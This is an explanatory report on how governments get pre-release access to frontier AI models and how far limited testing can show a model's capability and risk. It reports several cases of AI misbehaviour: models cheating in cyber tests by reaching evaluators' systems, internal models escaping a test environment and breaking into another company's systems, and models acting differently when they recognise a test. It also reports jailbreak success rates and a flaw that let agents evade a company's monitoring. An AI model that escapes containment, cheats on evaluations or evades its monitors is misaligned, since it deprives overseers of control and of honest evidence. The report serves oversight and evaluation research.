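# Government access to AI models before release, and what officials can judge from partial access

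## What pre-release sharing is and which governments get it

Pre-release access means that a developer lets outsiders use or inspect an AI model before releasing it. Private testing groups and some business customers get this access, and since 2024 a few governments have had it too. Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, let British and American officials examine new models days or weeks before the public can use them. The officials look mainly for abilities relevant to national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon.

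Most of this testing concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They need testing because their general abilities can be put to harmful uses that their developers did not design them for. For example, a model that has learned to write and repair software has also learned much of what someone would need to attack a bank, and its developer can find out how much only by testing it.

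### From training to release

A developer trains a model over weeks or months by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Along the way it saves copies, called checkpoints. The released model may differ from every checkpoint an outsider has tried, because training continued afterwards. METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically call for tests during training as well as before and after deployment.

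A late snapshot of a model resembles the released version more closely than an early one, but leaves very little time to act on test results. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects some of the dates that private testers have published. METR had its first snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-5 on July 10, 2025 and preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model six days later, on August 7. That is probably enough time to tighten a filter or postpone a launch, but hardly enough to retrain a model. In April 2026, the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days and two snapshots to test GPT-5.5.

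Before release, the developer adds safeguards: training, filters and account rules meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. Training the model to refuse changes its weights. Other safeguards are separate from the model, so a company can offer the same model with more protection to some people and less to others. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, explains that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of a model called Claude Mythos 5. A tester may want the protected version, to see whether the safeguards hold, or an unprotected one, to see what the model could do for someone who got past them.

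By this time the company's own staff have usually been working with the model, a stage that Apollo Research (2025), a testing organisation, calls internal deployment because the system is available only to the organisation that developed it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and two colleagues at a Washington think tank, says this stage usually lasts weeks or months. Its example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, which Anthropic's staff had for at least six weeks before the company announced that it existed. A model that writes code inside the company could in principle sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside machines. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a test on the eve of release comes too late to address such dangers.

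Developers now often release a model in two steps. A limited release gives it only to customers the company has chosen, and a general release then opens it to anyone who signs up. In June 2026 a government took a direct part in limited releases for the first time on such a scale: OpenAI restricted a new model at the request of President Trump's administration, and hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Along with the model, the developer publishes a system card, a document that reports its tests and the known risks. Outside testers' findings often reach the public only through this document.

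A government can get access at any of these points. The furthest-reaching American offer is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2. It told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can consult the government about models still under development, then give it access for up to 30 days before the models go to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The 30-day period therefore comes before limited release, and the public may have to wait longer. Officials can also keep testing after release, when they have the same version as everyone else but can no longer stop anyone from using it.

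### The testing bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the oldest body that does this work. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it studies the risks that advanced AI poses to national security and public safety and ways to reduce them. It has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits.

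AISI depends on companies agreeing to share their models because it has no legal power to make them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026, it lost early access for 17 days after the White House asked developers to hold back new models. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, has defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

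The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops methods of measurement, and is the industry's main US government contact for testing. Its access also rests on agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from other agencies can take part in the testing, including on classified premises.

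The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and hacks, wants to use the models as well as test them. Under Executive Order 14409, its director uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems count as a "covered frontier model" in the voluntary scheme. This label is much narrower than the usual meaning of "frontier model" because it depends only on cyber capability. A developer can't refuse the label, even though it may refuse to hand over the model. Christopher Koopman, the head of a technology think tank, raised this objection in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026).

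"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026. As Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) makes clear, "access" can mean using a model through a service the company controls, running a copy inside a government system, or testing one on the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not disclose whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model under the new scheme. Before the scheme existed, however, the NSA and CAISI both had Mythos Preview in April, while Anthropic was withholding it from the public, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). When access depends on separate negotiations, an agency with an obvious use for a model can easily go without it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government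 networks, did not have Mythos Preview.

In the European Union, access has a basis in law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in January 2024 to supervise general-purpose models. The office has more than 125 staff, only some of them technical. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate these models, demand information from the companies that provide them and impose penalties, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The office is a regulator, while AISI and CAISI are closer to laboratories that companies have invited in, so companies have more reason to be guarded with the office, which can fine them.

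Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up institutes modelled on Britain's. Having an institute does not by itself give a government access to models before release. Some governments will learn about a new model only from an ally's findings. Sharing such findings is part of AISI's job.

### What each side wants

Governments want early access mainly because it gives them time. Suppose a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. If everyone gets it on the same day, attackers and defenders start at the same time, but defenders need longer because they must write a fix and then get thousands of organisations to install it. A few weeks of early access lets officials learn what the model can do and start on the fixes. Executive Order 14409 sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes,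 and it lets the government help choose the trusted partners who get a model early. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, adds that pre-release review could catch routes to abuse sooner. It also warns that the review could miss risks if big developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the time is too short.

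Governments also have less protective motives. NIST wants the agreements to give officials a clear picture of international competition in AI, and the NSA wants good tools. In May 2026, Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools (Defense One, 2026). Current and former officials told *The New York Times* that the agency was using a version of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks, and to see how well the model found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency that uses a model this way can learn a lot about how it performs on the tasks the agency cares about, but a model that does well on those tasks may still be dangerous as a product.

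Companies get expert help that they would otherwise have to pay for and might not be able to hire at all. Specialists at the AI Security Institute (AISI) attack a developer's safeguards and report the weaknesses, and their pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. They have received non-public tools and details of safeguards for this work, according to the institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Government testers can also draw on classified knowledge about weapons or enemy hackers that a private company may not have. Microsoft, which agreed to give models to both CAISI and AISI, said that testing helps it "stay ahead of risks", according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

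Sharing a model can also give a developer credibility, because a government test is better evidence of care than the developer's own word. The law firm Steptoe told clients in *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* that companies that take part in the American review might face less scrutiny from regulators or sell to the government faster. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the American scheme voluntary in name only. Both accounts may be right about different companies, but in either case the developer supplies the evidence and has a stake in the result.

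### What officials usually do not see

A government that receives a model still lacks most of what its developer knows. It normally doesn't get the training data, which could help testers tell whether the model was trained on virology papers, or had seen the test questions before and was partly reciting the answers. Executive Order 14409 mentions access to models but not to the data used to train them, although the Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about training data and how they built the model. European law requires providers to publish a summary of the content they trained on, which reveals much less than the data itself would.

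Officials also mostly cannot see the strongest internal models. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, each model behind the major chatbots spends months inside its company before release, and policymakers and outside auditors cannot see its dangers during that time. This is slightly overstated for 2026, because CAISI's 40 evaluations included unreleased models. But CAISI has not shown that it sees each company's best model, and an official testing a model due for release next month may not know that the company is already running a better one.

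Nothing technical prevents companies from showing more. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a private nonprofit, examine their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write out before they answer. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR has no power over any of the four, yet it got a wider view than the usual government test provides. The companies had agreed to this access for a pilot exercise, and they could decline the next one.

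Company plans are the hardest thing for outsiders to see. Officials who test one model learn little about how soon the next will arrive or how much of its development the company has handed to AI. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, described the plan as a way to give Washington a closer look.

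After a test, officials have results for one or two snapshots of a model, tested with a particular set of safeguards in however many days the developer allowed. Ministers and agency heads need to know about the product millions of people will use, and sometimes about models the company has not mentioned. Can officials judge a model's capability and risk from the part its developer shows them?

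## What each kind of access shows and how far a test result reaches

How much officials can judge depends on what they want to know and on what the developer lets them do. They may ask about a model's capability, which is what it can do when pushed, or its propensity, which is what it tends to do unprompted. A model may be able to write working attack code but never do so until someone asks, while a model with mediocre hacking skills may sometimes start hacking when its user wanted something else. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes tests of both kinds, as well as tests of whether safeguards hold under attack and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a harmful task. Officials can infer little about any one of these questions from a reassuring result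 on another.

### From a briefing to a desk inside the company

At the lowest level of access, officials don't get the model. The company briefs them or gives them documents, and they learn what it tested, how, and what it says it found. A specialist in pathogens can tell from this whether the company's questions were too easy, but can't check the answers. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that developers may report results only with safeguards in place, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around them. Documents are more useful to testers who also have the model. For instance, OpenAI told METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This is only an assurance from an interested party, though it would be awkward for OpenAI to give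 it falsely.

Black-box access with the safeguards on puts officials in roughly the position of a customer. They send prompts and read outputs through an API, a connection to a model running on the company's machines. This shows them what an ordinary user would get, and whether the safeguards stop the attacks officials think to try. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* separates testing safeguards from measuring capability. Testing safeguards takes skilled attackers. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, attacks that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests, even against the best-defended systems. Officials may also care who reads their prompts, since a question about a weapon can itself be secret. Anthropic's outside testers use settings that prevent the company from storing the content, according to the Future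 of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

Testing a model with its safeguards on doesn't fully show what it can do. If the model declines to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the ability or the safeguards stopped it. To let the tester find out, developers can supply a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse harmful requests, and disable the filters that screen prompts and answers. CAISI often gets this kind of access. Tests without safeguards don't show how hard the safeguards would be to get past, so an assessment of misuse needs both versions. A helpful-only model also isn't exactly the model the public will use, and officials have to allow for that when they apply the result to the product.

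Some testers can read a model's raw reasoning in full, while others get a summary. The raw text can show whether a model lacked a fact, misread the task or decided to refuse. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, notes that much of what researchers know about models deliberately underperforming in tests comes from reading such text. But the text may leave out whatever drove the answer, and it may be losing value as evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that, judging by the institute's pre-release tests, several of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. Experts also disagree on how to classify this access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues count raw reasoning as black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues, who borrow their levels, put it one level higher.

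That higher level is grey-box access, a limited view into the model or limited power to change it. It can include permission to fine-tune, which means training the model further on the tester's own examples. Testers can then study what someone with time and data could get the model to do. This matters most when the public can download the weights or customers can fine-tune through an API, but it is also relevant to what a thief could do. In October 2026 AISI reported on protein models whose developers had tried to make them safer by filtering the training data. The filtering worked well as a safeguard, but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. A tester who could only send prompts would have seen only that the filtering worked. A drawback of fine-tuning as a test is that it can teach a model new abilities as well as reveal existing ones. If a model passes after two weeks of fine-tuning,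 its testers have to show that it did not simply learn the answers from the added training.

Grey-box testers may also see log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Suppose a model, asked whether to launch an attack, answers yes once in 1,000 tries. A tester would need thousands of tries to measure that rate from outputs alone, but could read it from the log-probabilities of a single try. This works less well for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, because no single word determines what the agent does.

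White-box access lets testers examine a model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Testers can look for internal patterns that accompany lying, or alter the activations to see the effect. They can also use gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output, to search for a prompt that breaks the safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues cite research in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that prompting had missed. White-box access is the best available way to look for abilities that nobody has managed to draw out, although researchers still interpret a model's internals imperfectly. The weights also don't show how the company uses the model, who can switch off its monitors or what other models it is training.

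Testers working inside a company can also examine the systems around its models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first such visit, in March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, which made monitors much less likely to look at it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester with only an API, or even the weights, could not have found it.

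In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They could ask staff how OpenAI had put its data together, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts. But they could not query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. So a "deeper" level of access does not always include the shallower ones, such as the ability to query a model, which every API customer has.

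Private organisations made both visits. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more. Charnock and colleagues want particularly serious concerns to go to a government body if the company fails to deal with them. Some official testers already work on similar problems. In July 2026, for example, AISI published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally.

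### How much access is enough

In early 2024, outside auditors could often only send a model prompts and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that they also needed white-box access and information about how the developer had trained and protected the model. Testers can't try every possible prompt, so they choose prompts based on their own ideas of what might go wrong. They would miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase sets off, unless they guessed the phrase. According to Hurel and colleagues' summary, the paper also argued that auditors who know nothing of a model's design may misidentify which feature of a prompt caused the output.

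*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (October 2024) is more positive about testing with prompts. It calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that such access gives concrete evidence about the actual system, works with any model design and carries less risk than deeper access. The two papers are closer than they seem, because both treat prompts alone as a minimum and the October paper does not settle when an auditor needs more access.

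Later standards address this question, but the first ones were vague. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, though it does specify that most model evaluations need at least 20 business days. AEF-1, another 2025 standard, calls for enough technical access to carry out the evaluation in question, which is sensible but hardly more specific.

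In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed a more usable way to match access to the model. Black-box access and minimal documentation might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk. A significant jump in capability might call for grey-box access and substantial information, including the methods behind the company's own tests. They suggest white-box access for even bigger jumps and for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. But nobody knows how big the jump is until someone has tested the model, so a developer that picks the level of access beforehand is partly guessing the size of the jump.

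The British institute's guidance, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on October 12, 2026, draws on three years of testing. It warns that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices that developers and others use to manage risk and oversee frontier systems, especially because risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI sets out the new practices and controls it considers most urgent and hopes they will later inform formal technical standards, but says it does not seek to impose requirements. If AISI is right about this timing, METR's objection to testing on the eve of release applies even when testers have white-box access.

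Developers have serious security reasons to limit access. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and someone with its activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct some of its parameters. A list of successful jailbreaks is dangerous if a tester stores it carelessly. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google funded, identify seven kinds of security risk in outside testing, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that outlasts the test. Their paper covers private evaluators, not governments, but a government office holding unreleased models from several rival companies would interest foreign spies at least as much.

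Officials also cannot assume that their own security is good enough. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after reporting in August 2026 that agents in one of them had acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design before resuming most of the work around the start of October.

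Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights, because visiting experts can't unlearn what they have seen. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest borrowing from American bank supervision, where certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. With strict enough rules, they argue, an embedded tester might be less of a risk than the developer's own engineers, who may be free to join a competitor without waiting. They also argue that testers who work on company machines in company offices can see more, with less danger of a leak, than testers who connect over the internet.

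Security is a good reason to control where testers work and what they may take out of the building. It's a much weaker reason to give them only a week, a limit that has more to do with launch schedules.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

Suppose testers ask a model to break into a practice network 20 times and it gets in once, so they know that it can. The 19 failures help them judge how reliable it is, but an attacker can usually try again. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. If the model had failed all 20 times, the testers would know only that it fails with those prompts, tools and time limits.

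Elicitation is the effort to improve those conditions and draw out a model's full ability, and it can change results greatly. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use in a test changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and even how fast the frontier seems to be moving. The institute also found, with the security testing company Irregular, that evaluators need large budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, to understand the hacking ability of recent models. A test with too small a budget can therefore make a capable model look weak, and good tests are becoming more expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that sharply rising computing costs and the pace of development were straining evaluators just as capabilities became harder to measure.

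If a model still fails under strong elicitation, when testers have the helpful-only version, good tools, a large budget and permission to fine-tune, it probably lacks the ability. In July 2026 an international network of government testing bodies, with ten members including Britain, the United States and the EU, finished its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to keep refining elicitation. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes advice from individual members. Singapore's institute discusses how to test the whole system that people use rather than the model alone. France's advises evaluators with limited time to first identify which results would change a decision, and to state the limits of their findings.

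Successes need checking too, because models cheat. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In one, a set-up mistake had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. A model that gets an answer by cheating shows a different ability from the one the testers set out to measure.

### What a clean set of runs can rule out

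For propensity the frequency matters, so the number of runs matters too. Suppose officials give a model 60 tasks in which it could do something harmful, such as deleting the logs of its own actions, and it never does. Call the true chance of the bad event on each run p. The chance of 60 clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)⁶⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with what the officials saw, set this equal to 5% and solve for p:

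(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If the true rate were above 4.9%, the officials would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one bad event, so they can put a 95% upper bound of about 4.9% on the rate. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives approximately the same bound. The officials have not shown that the rate is zero, and a rate of 3% would be consistent with their results.

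Rare behaviour is much harder to catch. If a model does something harmful once in 1,000 runs on average, the chance of seeing nothing in 300 runs is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. Yet if people then use the model a million times for similar tasks, the behaviour should occur about 1,000 times. Officials would need about 3,000 clean runs to bring the upper bound down to one in 1,000, and about three million to bring it down to one in a million. They can't do that many in a week when each run is a long exercise on a simulated network.

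Even these figures are optimistic. The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble actual use, but 60 runs are often, say, six tasks repeated ten times each, which is closer to evidence about six situations. The formula also assumes that testers notice every bad event. If they catch only half, the same 60 clean runs give an upper bound of about 9.7%. AISI presents its counts of cheating attempts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some.

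Testers can do better than random sampling by building situations that might lead a model to misbehave, then changing one feature at a time to learn which ones matter. AISI did something like this after getting an early snapshot from Anthropic in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. It looked for threats such as self-preservation and checked its findings by removing key features of the test environment. A single instance of misbehaviour in such a test proves that the behaviour is possible, but it may be much more or less common in ordinary use than in the test.

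Counting test runs this way assumes that the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. That can be false if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The model need not intend to deceive anyone, since it may have learned to be more careful in situations that look like tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues mention that Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that showed low rates of deception in tests. More runs don't help, because even three million clean runs in an obvious test are evidence only of how the model behaves in obvious tests.

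Making a test less obvious is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Raw reasoning and white-box access can help testers notice that a model suspects a test. They then know to trust a good result less, but they still don't know what the model would have done if it hadn't suspected a test.

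### From the tested snapshot to the released model

So far the evidence concerns only the version that the testers had. To carry a reassuring result over to the product, officials have to assume all of the following:

- Training after the snapshot added no relevant ability and changed no relevant tendency. This can fail in practice, as it did with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025.
- The released system has no better tools, instructions or computing budget than the one in the test.
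- The safeguards at release are at least as strong as those the officials tested, for every group of customers.
- The testers drew out as much ability as any user will manage while the model is in service, which may be a year or more.
- The test covered the situations that matter, and the model didn't behave better because it recognised a test.
- The scoring caught the bad events, and there were enough runs to rule out any rate that would do serious harm at the scale of actual use.

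Officials need far fewer assumptions to rely on an alarming result than on a reassuring one. Later training could remove a dangerous ability, but it may only teach the model to decline to use it. Officials who find such an ability in a snapshot can reasonably assume the product has it until the developer shows otherwise.

Officials can check some of the assumptions with little effort by asking the developer what has changed and rerunning part of the test on the final version. Anthropic has done some of this itself. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's outside testers sent it summaries of their initial findings, which it tried to reproduce and compared with its own investigations of both the snapshots and the final versions. This is useful, but it leaves the comparison to the company. A short rerun can also miss small changes. If later training raised the rate of some bad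 behaviour from zero to 5%, 60 new runs would have about a 95% chance of revealing it, but only about a 45% chance if the rate rose to 1%.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues explain that with three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. But a model can change significantly over the 20 business days in the European code, so a longer test may produce a firmer result about an older version. The sensible arrangement is probably a long period with an early snapshot, followed by a few days with the final version, which the developer doesn't change during that time.

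## The first joint British and American tests and the closer access that followed

### From a summit promise to signed agreements

Government testing before release began as a promise with very little detail. On November 2, 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met the main AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. According to *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's official statement of the outcome, they agreed that models need rigorous assessment before and after release. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders test the models developed in their own countries. In its press release, the UK government presented the agreement as a move away from leaving companies to decide alone whether their models were safe. But no company committed to hand over a particular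 model by a particular date, the statement set no minimum level of access, and the companies kept control over what to share.

Read literally, the statement gave Britain a fairly small role, since most of the leading developers were American, but Britain moved first. Its new institute, AISI, set out to have tests ready for models due in 2024, and later reported "real engagement from the leading companies". It tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, and shared the results with the American institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the British probably got the shallowest possible access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. That is thin evidence, but the post raises a sensible concern that users with much more time and newer techniques might find dangerous abilities that such a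 test had missed.

The American institute signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. OpenAI had made a similar deal with the British in June, according to *OpenAI Open to Federal Safety Testing*. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes two memoranda of understanding that would give the institute access to "major new models" before and after their release. The institute would also work with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with the British. NIST did not announce how many days of access the institute would get or what a company would have to do if a test went badly.

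### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first joint test covered an upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released under the same name on October 22, 2024. The testers, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), had a pre-deployment version for "a limited period". They did not say how many days they had or how their version differed from the released one. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release and published their report four weeks after it.

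Each institute ran its own tests, which together covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes gave many of the same tasks to the older Sonnet and to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, all of which were already public. If a new model does no better than one that people have been using for months, releasing it probably adds little danger. Comparing models is easier than estimating how dangerous one is, and a comparison was probably the most that a short test could support.

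In the hacking tests, the model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The Americans used 40 public challenges, allowed ten attempts at each, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Sonnet solved 13 of them (32.5%) and the best comparison model 14 (35%). The British used 47 challenges, 32 of them private so that the model was less likely to have seen the answers in training. On the 14 tasks that experts rated at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years' professional experience, Sonnet solved five (36%) and its predecessor four (29%). NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* warns that small differences like these may fall within the margin of error.

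The British testers also worked through some of the failed tasks by hand, giving hints to see how much help the model needed. In one difficult task, the model consistently found two of the three flaws but showed no sign of being able to exploit the hardest one, even with extra hints. This result is more informative than the score alone because it suggests that the model lacked a skill and had not just misunderstood the instructions.

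For biology, the Americans used five sets of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Sonnet did much worse than human experts on three sets, about as well on reading tables, and slightly better on interpreting DNA and protein sequences. It beat the experts on sequences only when the testers gave it programming tools, so testers using prompts alone would have underestimated its ability. None of the questions was directly about weapons. The British did not publish their biology findings, so outsiders could not tell whether they were alarming.

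The safeguard tests gave the clearest result. The British took an attack they had developed against the older Sonnet and used it unchanged on the new one. The new model complied 78% of the time on a selection of harmful requests from a public test set, and it complied with 98% of them at least once in five tries. The Americans, using variants of public jailbreaks, also got it to comply with most harmful requests. The British concluded that the safeguards they had tested "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers. A short test was enough for this conclusion, since more time could only have produced more successful attacks. But it covered only the protections built into the system, and a company can also limit misuse in other ways, such as by closing accounts.

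The institutes told readers not to treat the results as a judgment on whether Sonnet was safe to release. They had used a simple agent design and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. Most of the British hacking tasks were at the two lowest of six skill levels, and none were at the two levels that represent a nation state's skill. The testers expected users to find better ways to draw out the model's abilities and more thorough ways around its safeguards.

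### OpenAI's o1

The second joint test covered o1, which OpenAI released on December 5, 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on December 18 that they had tested an early version without all the mitigations planned for release. This version also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, which seriously limits an agent that acts only through tools. The testers adjusted their prompts, added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, and reran all the tests.

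This time there were no safeguard tests, probably because the safeguards were incomplete, but more American government agencies took part. Specialists from the NSA and CISA reviewed records of the hacking attempts, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* mentions help with biology from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security.

The table gives the main results from both joint tests. The hacking figures are the share of tasks a model solved at least once in ten attempts. The figures for improving AI models are on a scale from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the best human result).

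| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving AI models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

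One summary passage gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46%, but the detailed results and NIST's overview both have 36%.

The American hacking test was the only one in which o1 did clearly better than the comparison models. It solved every challenge that any of them had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. It solved one of the three on every attempt, another on three attempts out of ten and the last only once. If the testers had allowed one attempt at each, o1 would most likely have solved only the first. It also kept solving challenges late in its allowance of 100 messages, when the other models had levelled off, so a larger allowance might well have raised its score.

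Some of the low scores may understate what o1 could do. In one British set of tasks, the model had to use external tools and notice when they were faulty. The early o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. The trouble with tool calls is a likely cause. The institutes said that a version of o1 better optimised for tool use might do better on many of the tests, and made no claims about other versions. The low scores are therefore poor evidence about the model that OpenAI released, but that model could probably repeat the three cryptography successes.

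The British also said that limited time and the limitations of the exercise kept them from assessing o1's "ceiling of capabilities", which is the main thing officials worried about misuse need to know. After their biology tests, the Americans were similarly uncertain what o1's biological abilities meant for real-world risk. When they replaced multiple-choice questions with open ones, its scores generally fell, though many of its wrong answers were off by only one.

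OpenAI wrote in the o1 system card that the British and American government institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model," but it did not include their results.

The December report also allows a rough check on the earlier Sonnet test, because the institutes compared o1 with the released version of Sonnet. The released version solved 14 of the 40 American hacking challenges, one more than the pre-release version, and its average success rate across all attempts was 29.8%, up from 26.5%. Some of that rise may be noise or the effect of a different agent set-up, because the rates for the other comparison models, which had not changed, moved by up to two percentage points between the reports. On these tasks at least, the version that officials tested seems to have been a fair guide to the released one.

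### Closer access in 2025

On September 12, 2025, both companies published accounts of working much more closely with the two governments. By then the American institute had become CAISI and the British one had its present name. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work that began with consultations and grew into access at several stages of development. Officials tested successive versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and preventing jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models were released.

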